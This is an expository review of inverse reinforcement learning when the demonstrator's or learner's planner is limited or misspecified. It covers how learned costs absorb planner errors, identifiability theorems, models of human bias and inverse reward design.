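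Yao and colleagues measured this ambiguity in small simulated problems where several experts shared a reward but had different, unknown discount factors. With two experts in the simplest problem, every pair of discount factors they tried had a reward that fit perfectly, and about 40% of those rewards generalised badly to new tasks. With three experts, they tested discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true factors had a fitting reward in all three problems. Each extra expert adds one unknown value per state, but one equation per action in each state.

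This test used the experts' exact policies. Yao and colleagues' algorithm based on maximum-entropy IRL matches the experts' behaviour only within a tolerance, so it may rule out fewer wrong factors. Their linear programming algorithm recovered the order of the factors but not their values. In one problem it estimated them as about 0, 0.35 and 1. Its rewards still generalised well, so an engineer who only wants to transfer a reward to similar tasks may not need the exact factors.

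The search takes much more computation as experts are added. For three experts, a grid with steps of 0.01 has about a million combinations, each requiring a separate reward fit. Yao and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to pick promising combinations to try next, and needed at most 100 fits in the simplest problem.

Discount factors describe only one kind of limit. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, inferred how much computation a person or program spends on each decision. They model its choices as

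$$\pi(a|s)=\sum_\beta p(\beta)\,\pi(a|s;R,\beta),$$

where $\beta$ is the computation budget and $p(\beta)$ is how often the demonstrator uses it. Training adjusts the reward $R$ and the distribution $p$ together. This is affordable for anytime algorithms, which have a usable answer at every stage, since one run to the largest budget also gives the answers for all smaller ones. The trajectory optimisers used for driving belong to this group.

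Jacob and colleagues tried this on simulated agents in a maze with five exits of unknown reward. The agents searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead and judged the positions they reached by a rule of thumb. Given the search procedure and the form of that rule, the method recovered the search depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next moves. A model that treated mistakes as random noise predicted 20%, and one with a fixed depth of 20 steps predicted 16%. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the method's remaining errors came entirely from the inferred exit rewards. Knowing the planner almost exactly was therefore not enough to recover the reward.

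In human chess games, the inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. But the researchers learned the value of positions beforehand and kept it fixed while fitting the budgets, so the results support the inferred budgets but do not test whether inferring a budget gives a better reward. Inferring the budget also improved prediction only slightly, from 43.6% of moves with a fixed budget to 44.2%.

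This remedy can fail if the real planner is not among the candidates. A model that allows only for different search depths cannot represent a driver with a wrong map, so the learned reward may still encode the map's errors.

### Choosing environments that expose the reward

A second city with longer waits at left turns showed that the penalty from the first city was wrong. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-phase method in which the learner chooses the environments where the expert demonstrates.

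1. Collect demonstrations in each available environment in turn, until the estimated reward is reliable enough to guide the choice.
2. For every environment, calculate how strongly the best behaviour there depends on parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. Ask the expert to demonstrate where this dependence is greatest, update the reward and repeat.

They proved a bound on the loss from planning with the learned reward in any environment $P$. After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the loss is

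$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}\right)+O\!\left(g_\perp(P)B_\theta^2\right),$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here $d_U$ counts the independent parts of the reward that the available environments can reveal, $d_\star$ adjusts for noise in the demonstrations, and $B_\theta$ limits the size of the reward's weights. The term $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much behaviour in $P$ depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. It is zero for the environments in the original set. For a new one it may not be, and more demonstrations in the old environments cannot reduce it.

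Villin and colleagues tested the method on random problems with 20 states and ten available environments. The table gives the largest loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. In the evenly varied sets of environments, all pairs differed by similar amounts, while in the uneven sets some environments were nearly redundant and others unusual.

| How the learner got its demonstrations | Evenly varied set | Uneven set |
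|---|---|---|
| All from one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Each environment in turn | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Two-phase method | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Active choice from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |

In the evenly varied sets, most of the benefit came from using several environments at all. Choosing them carefully mattered more in the uneven sets. In a separate test with 100 mazes, active choice from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking the mazes in turn with 100. Active choice often picked unsolvable mazes. An expert who cannot reach any goal wanders evenly, which shows that all the non-goal squares have the same value.

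These results assume that the expert plans as well as the learner does. Villin and colleagues also analysed experts who plan worse. They found that the bound gains an extra term proportional to the expert's own loss under the true reward, and that this term remains however many demonstrations the learner has. Their analysis covers an expert who is more random than the learner assumes, because such an expert acts as if every reward were smaller by the same factor.

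However, it requires a single reward, close to the true one, that explains the expert's behaviour in every environment. The left-turn example does not meet this requirement because no single penalty fits both cities, so the bound does not apply to the reward that training would produce.

The method also requires environments that engineers can rearrange and an expert who is available on request, and recorded taxi trips provide neither. Each reward update requires solving the planning problem in every environment used so far. The experiments covered only small problems with linear rewards.

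### Training one cost through several planners

Villin and colleagues varied the dynamics and kept the planner the same. SC-AIRL comes closer to varying the planner, since its reward has to serve policies with four different depths. Its discriminator sees only their mixture, though, so one policy can make up for another's mistakes. A stricter procedure would run each planner separately on the same cost and add up the losses:

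$$\sum_i L(P_i(c_\theta),D).$$

The three-step example shows what this could achieve. In that example, a planner matches the demonstrator when it scores option B between A's value of 1 and C's value of 4. The table gives B's score under different learned rewards.

| Rewards along B | Horizon 1 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3, −3, 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 0, 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
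| 0, 0, 3 (true) | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The rewards in the first three rows all fit a planner with horizon 1. Adding a planner with horizon 3 rules out the row that counts B's reward twice. The second row is ruled out only when training also includes horizon 2, so the protection from training with several horizons may not extend to horizons that training skips. The true rewards do not fit the shorter horizons. The remaining rewards are a shaped version of the true ones and are safe to use at all three horizons.

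Sometimes no single cost works for every planner. In the left-turn example, any penalty that works for the planner without the wait causes errors in the planner with it. Training would compromise between them or favour whichever planner has more weight in the total. The engineer could drop the faulty planner, or give each planner its own correction and discard the corrections after training, much as SC-AIRL does with its critics. But a flexible correction could also absorb part of the true objective, so the engineer would have to keep it small. Each added planner also requires more computation.

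### Better planning during training, then a test of the frozen cost

A more direct remedy is to solve the planning problem accurately before each update of the cost. Engineers often stop the solver early because ordinary backpropagation has to store every iteration. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling Up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, removed the need for this storage in value iteration networks, which run value iteration on a learned map of rewards. Their method computes the derivative from the final values alone, as differentiable MPC does, so the planner can run as many iterations as necessary without using more memory. They needed only about 15 iterations to compute the derivative, whatever the size of the map.

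The results depended on the type of network. The table gives success rates for planning the movements of a two-jointed robot arm on a 36×36 map, averaged over runs with 30, 50 and 80 planning iterations.

| Network | Ordinary backpropagation | Derivative at the final values |
|---|---|---|
| Basic value iteration network | 74.8% | 56.3% |
| Version that uses the map's symmetries | 65.7% | 98.5% |
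| Version with memory gates | 70.6% | 93.6% |

On large mazes, the gated version ran out of memory with ordinary backpropagation but succeeded almost every time with the new derivative. With only about 10 iterations, performance dropped more with the new derivative than with ordinary backpropagation, because the values had not settled. Zhao and colleagues did not test the learned rewards with another planner.

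Running the solver to convergence removes the error from stopping early, such as the shifted minimum in the bowl example, but not the errors from a short horizon or a wrong map. A trajectory optimiser can also converge to the wrong local minimum, so it needs several starting plans too. If demonstrations are scarce, a longer training horizon can make imitation worse through overfitting, as Xu and colleagues showed with their bound.

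Whatever the training method, engineers can test the frozen cost before they rely on it. They can run it with the training planner and with others that have longer horizons, more starting plans, a corrected model or a different algorithm, then compare all the plans with demonstrations held back from training. They don't need to know the true objective to do this. In the left-turn example, the planner with correct waits would not turn on trip 2, although the driver did, and that mismatch would reveal the extra penalty.

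A mismatch is harder to interpret when the demonstrator is a person, because a better planner may find a route the person missed. Someone has to look at the plans that differ and judge whether they are improvements. Agreement can also mislead if all the planners share a fault. For example, two route planners that use the same wrong map can both appear to work well with a cost that compensates for the map's errors.

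The test takes only some computing time and the work of building a second planner. Averaging several reward networks and restarting policies during training helped in the retraining experiments, and these methods are worth adding when the failures come from states that training rarely visited.

### When the planner will not change

If a cost will only run with the planner it was trained through, the planner errors it encodes don't need to be removed and may even help, as they did for the miniature racing car. The engineer still has to check that the cost works on new roads, because its correction for those errors can fail in a new situation even when the planner stays the same.

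Keeping the planner unchanged takes more than leaving its software alone. Many controllers stop their solver after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of steps, so a faster processor gives them more steps. As in the bowl example, the extra steps can carry the plan past the demonstrated one. Correcting an error in the map also changes the planner's model. An engineer who relies on an absorbed correction should therefore fix the number of solver steps, store the horizon, starting plans and map version with the cost, and retrain the cost when any of them changes.

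## Whether a learned cost can be read as the demonstrator's preferences

An engineer who never changes the planner can use a learned cost without knowing what the demonstrator wanted. But the learned cost has to resemble the demonstrator's true objective if it will be used with a better planner to outperform the demonstrator, or to report what drivers value. Whether it does depends on both the planner used in training and how the demonstrator plans.

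### The learner's planner and the demonstrator's

Suppose drivers only want to save time and can choose between two routes. Route X takes 7 minutes, 5 for the first stretch and 2 for the second. Route Y takes 9 minutes, 3 for the first stretch and 6 for the second. A planner that counts the whole trip picks X, and one that counts only the first stretch picks Y. The table shows what training has to do to a cost that starts as plain travel time.

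| Driver counts | Training planner counts | Driver takes | Change to the cost of Y | Whole-trip planner with the learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trip | Whole trip | X | None needed | Takes X |
| First stretch | First stretch | Y | None needed | Takes X and beats the driver by 2 minutes |
| Whole trip | First stretch | X | Penalty of more than 2 minutes | Takes X, but overestimates Y |
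| First stretch | Whole trip | Y | Bonus of more than 2 minutes | Takes Y and loses 2 minutes |

If the driver and the planner used in training have the same limits, travel time explains the driver's choice and training has no error to correct. Shared short-sightedness can even help, because a better planner can then use the learned cost to improve on the driver.

If the training planner is weaker than the driver, the learned cost includes a correction for the planner's errors. Here the correction is the penalty on Y, which does no harm until the roads change. Suppose a new bridge cuts Y's second stretch from 6 minutes to 3, so Y now takes 6 minutes in total and X still takes 7. With any penalty above 2 minutes, a whole-trip planner assigns Y a cost above 8 and still chooses X.

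If the driver is the weaker planner, training represents the driver's mistake as a preference. A whole-trip planner can reproduce the choice of Y only if Y has a bonus, as though the driver enjoyed the view. The training planner has no failing for this bonus to offset, so the bonus is not absorbed error. It is also harder to detect, because planners that count one stretch and planners that count both will all choose Y, as the driver did, and comparing their plans with the demonstrations will not reveal it.

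In practice, the demonstrator and the training planner seldom differ in only one respect. A driver may look further ahead than the training planner but rely on an older map. The learned cost can then contain both a correction for the planner's short horizon and a bonus that accounts for the driver's map errors.

### Shared limits still leave the reward ambiguous

When the driver and the training planner both count only the first stretch, travel time fits the demonstrations, but so do costs that would mislead a better planner. At each junction, such a driver compares only the roads leaving it. Training could therefore add 10 minutes to every road that leaves the far end of X's first stretch without changing any of a one-stretch planner's choices. A whole-trip planner would then count 17 minutes for X and take Y.

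Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that this problem is general. They let the weight $d(t)$ on a reward $t$ steps away be any function that starts at 1. It can fall exponentially, as $\gamma^t$, or hyperbolically, as $1/(1+kt)$, or it can stay at 1 up to some step and then drop to 0, which they call bounded planning. Their result compares the demonstrator's function with a second one that gives the next step a different weight. In almost every environment where episodes have a limited length, each reward has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under the demonstrator's function but different behaviour under the second. This holds even if the learner knows the demonstrator's function exactly and has unlimited data.

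A 10-step horizon and a 20-step horizon both give the next step full weight, so this result does not cover a change from one to the other. A companion theorem covers that change, but it guarantees only that the problem occurs in some environment. Neither theorem implies that training will produce the harmful counterpart. For example, a cost with a few weights shared across the whole map, like the one in the taxi study, cannot add 10 minutes to the roads at one junction.

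Knowing the discount function may not even be enough to predict what a person will do. Skalse and Abate give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership for a reward of −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy the benefits for 30. Going home gives 0 at any point. With hyperbolic weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the full plan is worth

$$-1-\frac{16}{2}+\frac{30}{3}=1$$

before the purchase. Once the person has the membership, the rest of the plan is worth $-16+\frac{30}{2}=-1$, so going home now looks better. A person who does not foresee this change buys the membership and never exercises. One who does foresee it goes straight home, and one who sticks to the original plan exercises. The three have the same reward and the same discounting, and they behave in three different ways.

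A learner that assumes exponential discounting, under which plans never reverse like this, will misinterpret the person who buys the membership and then goes home. To explain that behavior, the learned reward must make buying and then leaving at least as good as leaving at once, so the purchase, or going home after it, must be rewarding. The learner therefore mistakes the person's failure of foresight for a liking for buying memberships.

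### Which mistakes the learner can ignore

Some wrong assumptions about demonstrators do no such damage. Skalse and Abate, in their fullest treatment of the subject, worked out exactly which ones the standard methods tolerate. They call a method robust to an error if the reward it learns despite that error is always equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

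Whether a learned cost can be read as the demonstrator's preferences depends on what the learner assumes about the demonstrator. Many methods assume Boltzmann rationality: the demonstrator picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the action's value if the best possible behaviour follows, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the demonstrator favours higher-value actions.

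| Learner's assumption | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator is optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the demonstrator sometimes tries every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong degree of randomness |

A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality infers values from how often a driver takes each action, so it gives the most frequent action the highest value. Suppose a driver takes the best route 40% of the time and three worse ones 20% each. The learned reward will rank the best route highest, whatever process produced those frequencies. The learner can therefore ignore a mistake if, in every situation, it happens less often than the right choice. This condition fails for a driver who usually takes the second-best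 route, and for the short-sighted driver who usually takes Y. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers only the environment and discount factor used in training.

Confusing two kinds of noise can be enough to break this condition. At the earlier junction, the best route is on the left and five slightly worse ones are on the right. A maximum-entropy driver turns right more often, so a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would wrongly conclude that the best route is on the right.

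Skalse and Abate proved that inferring a reward does not tolerate any error in the assumed dynamics if the model of the demonstrator derives behaviour from $Q^*$, so a more refined description of the noise would not help. They also found that arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour can lead to a very different inferred reward. This second result is less serious than it sounds, because their proof uses rewards close to zero. A driver who is almost indifferent between two roads might take one of them 50.1% of the time, and a finite sample could easily show 49.9%, which reverses the inferred preference. If the learner can rule out such weak preferences, the proof no longer applies.

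These are worst cases. For ordinary ones, Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), who found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but also that a more accurate model reduces them. Improving the model of the demonstrator is therefore worthwhile, even though nobody can make it perfect.

### Behaviour alone does not identify the planner

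In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that fitting a model to more behaviour is not enough to work out what the demonstrator wants. He considered the most favourable case, in which a system has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought even this problem was wide open, because fitting the table better only leads to better imitation. To do better than the person, the system needs to know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, but the model that predicts behaviour best includes those mistakes. Christiano therefore called the model of human error "the main affair".

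Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a theorem. They define a planner $p$ as any function that takes a reward and returns a policy. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, some planner satisfies

$$p(R)=\pi.$$

For any policy $\pi$, there is a planner $p$ that returns $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Any behaviour is therefore compatible with any reward, unless the learner assumes something about the planner.

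A system that acts on its guess can do very badly. For any reward $R$, let $G$ be the difference in value between the best and worst policies under $R$. Whatever policy the system chooses, it falls at least $G/2$ short of the best policy under either $R$ or $-R$. Since both rewards fit the person's behaviour, the system cannot rule out losing at least half of the worst possible loss.

Preferring simple explanations does not solve this problem, even though a planner that ignores its reward looks like a contrived explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They found three absurd pairs whose programs are about as short as any pair's can be.

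| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always returns the observed policy | 0 everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for any other | Wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails |

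If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, running the planner on the reward computes that behaviour. The pair therefore cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Each absurd pair consists of that description plus a few instructions, so its length is close to the minimum.

The greedy pair is the extreme case of a cost learned at a short horizon. A greedy planner maximizes only the immediate reward, so the reward has to contain the result of all the planning. MacGlashan and Littman's reward for horizon 6 contained part of that result, since it sloped towards the goal like a value function. The greedy pair's reward represents the goal only as a list of the actions that lead to it.

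This reward can work better than a partly planned one when the horizon is longer. If all plans have the same number of steps, a planner with any horizon can maximise the reward by copying the demonstrator, because the demonstrated policy earns the maximum of 1 at every step. If trips end at the destination, a planner could earn more by taking longer to get there, but a reward of 0 for demonstrated actions and −1 for all others avoids this. The drawback is that the reward does not adapt when the world changes, so it still favours the usual turn if roadworks block the usual route. A better planner also can never use it to find a better route than the demonstrator's.

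Demonstrations in several environments can rule out some of these explanations. If a driver makes different turns at the same junction in two versions of a city, one fixed reward for actions cannot encode both policies. But a planner that ignores its reward can still return a different policy for each city. Reversing the signs also still works, because a planner that minimises the opposite reward produces the same behaviour in every environment. The reversed planner and reward are about as simple as the originals, so we cannot use simplicity to tell whether a person likes or hates what they seem to pursue.

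Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable explanation of a person is more complex than the absurd ones. Their main argument is that a reasonable explanation has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, thinking of an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect is apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The weakest part of the argument is the conjecture that the reasonable explanation is longer than the absurd ones. If a person's behaviour comes from a planner and a reward, the shortest way to describe it may be to describe both and run the planner on the reward. The greedy pair's reward would then contain the real planner and the real reward, inside the program that computes the list of actions, so the reasonable explanation would be about as short as the absurd ones. The learner needs a further assumption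 either way, because a tie in length doesn't identify the right explanation.

### Building in a model of human error

People routinely judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions" about what others want and how they go wrong. An algorithm could use such assumptions too.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already built some in. One of their examples is a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that assumes near-optimal choices could predict the smoking very well and still be wrong about what the person values. Their own model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting. Without false beliefs, it gives an action $a$ in state $s$ the expected utility

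$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]=\frac{1}{1+kd}U(s,a)+\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\right],$$

where $U$ is the person's utility, $d$ the delay before the action and $k$ the strength of discounting. The person is more likely to pick actions with a higher expected utility. When the moment to act arrives, the delay is back at zero, and temptation is strongest. A naive person predicts the later action $a'$ without taking this into account, but a sophisticated person takes it into account and plans around it.

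In a small simulated town, a naive person who prefers a vegetarian café takes the shortest route there, which passes a doughnut shop, and ends up going into the doughnut shop instead. A sophisticated person with the same preferences takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Evans and colleagues compute the probability of each combination of utilities, beliefs, discounting and noise, given the observed walks.

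In one test, the person ate at the doughnut shop on two outings and took the long way to the café on a third. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A model that assumes the person is time-consistent infers a preference for doughnuts and must treat the detour as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the person preferred the café.

This agreement is encouraging but weak. With 50 people, 54% is compatible with an even split, and there was no true preference to check either answer against. In another test, people saw a single walk and did not know what the walker believed. Both they and the model rated false beliefs and plain preference as more likely explanations than temptation. The walker might not have known about a nearer doughnut shop, or might have liked the second one better. So even with a good list of human errors, one or two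 walks can still fit several explanations.

This answers Christiano only in part. He accepted that simple models of error can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. A town with a few places to eat is also a narrow domain. The work answers Armstrong and Mindermann only in the way they allow for, by adding an assumption that doesn't come from the data. Evans and colleagues made the sensible choice to leave anti-greedy planners and people who want nothing out of the model.

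### Rewards as settings and rewards as evidence

Research on the optimal reward problem separates the reward that drives behaviour from the reward that expresses preferences, which the positions so far assume are the same for a demonstrator. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) distinguish the designer's reward, which expresses the designer's preferences and is used to judge the agent, from a guiding reward, which is a parameter that guides the agent's planning. In small test problems and the board game Othello, they found that an agent could do better by using some of its computing time to improve its guiding reward instead of using all of it to plan with the designer's reward.

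On this view, a learned cost is a setting of the planner, like its horizon or step size. It can work well or badly without describing anyone's preferences, as with the substitute costs for driving.

The same distinction creates a difficulty for inverse reinforcement learning that a perfect model of the planner would not remove. The simulated bird's reward included a bonus for actions it had not taken recently. A learner that knew exactly how far ahead the bird plans and recovered its reward without error would recover this bonus too, although the designer cared only about worms. One would probably want the designer's objective for the bird, but for people one may want the agent's own reward instead. Christiano notes that the most principled answer to what a human brain optimises may be reproductive success, which is not what anyone hopes to learn from a person's choices. Somebody has to decide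 which of the two counts as the preference, because observing behaviour cannot settle it.

A reward that serves as a setting can still be informative about what its designer wanted. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a hand-written reward as evidence, to be interpreted in the light of the situations the designer had in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, $w^*$ the weights that express what the designer wanted, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. They assume that

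$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\mid\xi\sim\pi(\xi\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\right]\right).$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ gives the features of a trajectory $\xi$, and $\pi$ is the robot's way of planning. In words, the designer probably wrote a reward that makes this robot behave well in this environment. The method works backwards from the written reward to the objectives that would make it a good choice.

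In a test of inverse reward design, a designer wants a simulated robot to reach a target and prefer dirt paths to grass, but forgets that lava exists. The training map has no lava, so any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour. The method therefore treats the true weight as unknown. Combined with cautious planning, which prepares for the worst of the plausible rewards, it steered the robot around lava on new maps. The same caution would also make the robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method worked less well when the robot could identify terrain only through a classifier trained without lava.

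The same idea could help with absorbed error, because the formula includes the robot's planner. With the left-turn penalty of 20 seconds, the old planner, whose map lacks the waits, avoids the left turn on trip 1 and takes it on trip 2. An engineer who now knows about the waits can ask which objective makes these two routes good in the real city.

| Possible objective | Cost of the old planner's two routes | Lowest possible cost |
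|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 310 + 320 = 630 | 630 |
| Travel time, plus a real dislike of left turns worth 20 seconds | 310 + 340 = 650 | 640 |

Travel time alone explains the penalty better than a real dislike of left turns does, so the engineer can drop the penalty when correcting the map. This only works if the engineer still has the old planner and its map. If the engineer had scored the routes on the old map, which leaves out the waits, a real dislike of left turns would have looked like the better explanation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used one model of the world for both planning and scoring, and did not try the method on costs learned from demonstrations.

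### What three uses of a learned cost require

**Imitation with the same planner** is the least demanding use of a learned cost. The plans only have to match the demonstrator's in the situations where the system will run, and demonstrations held back from training can test whether they do. Even a reward that only lists the demonstrator's actions would be enough if the list covered those situations.

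If a stronger optimiser is going to use the learned cost as its target, the cost has to rank the right plans highest, including plans that neither the demonstrator nor the training planner ever tried. For this to happen, either the training planner has to share the demonstrator's systematic limits, or the demonstrator has to make the remaining mistakes less often than the right choice. The cost also has to be accurate in the states the optimiser will reach, and inaccuracy there was the likely problem in several of the failed retraining tests.

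An optimiser that improves on the demonstrator will disagree with the demonstrations, so someone has to use other evidence to judge which is right. For example, an engineer could show the driver both routes with their full times, 7 minutes for X and 9 for Y. If the driver then picks X, the earlier choice of Y was probably a mistake, and the bonus should be removed.

A learned cost can lead to good plans without showing what the demonstrator values. For example, adding a shaping term based on distance to the destination leaves the best route unchanged, but makes it look as if the demonstrator values each kilometre of progress for its own sake. It is therefore unsafe to read individual weights or the costs of individual steps as preferences. A claim about preferences is safer if it compares complete outcomes and holds for every cost that fits the behaviour under a plausible model of the planner.

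That model needs evidence from outside the demonstrations, such as which roads the driver knew, how far ahead the driver was thinking or whether the driver regretted the trip. Asking the driver helps, but the answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's accounts of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.
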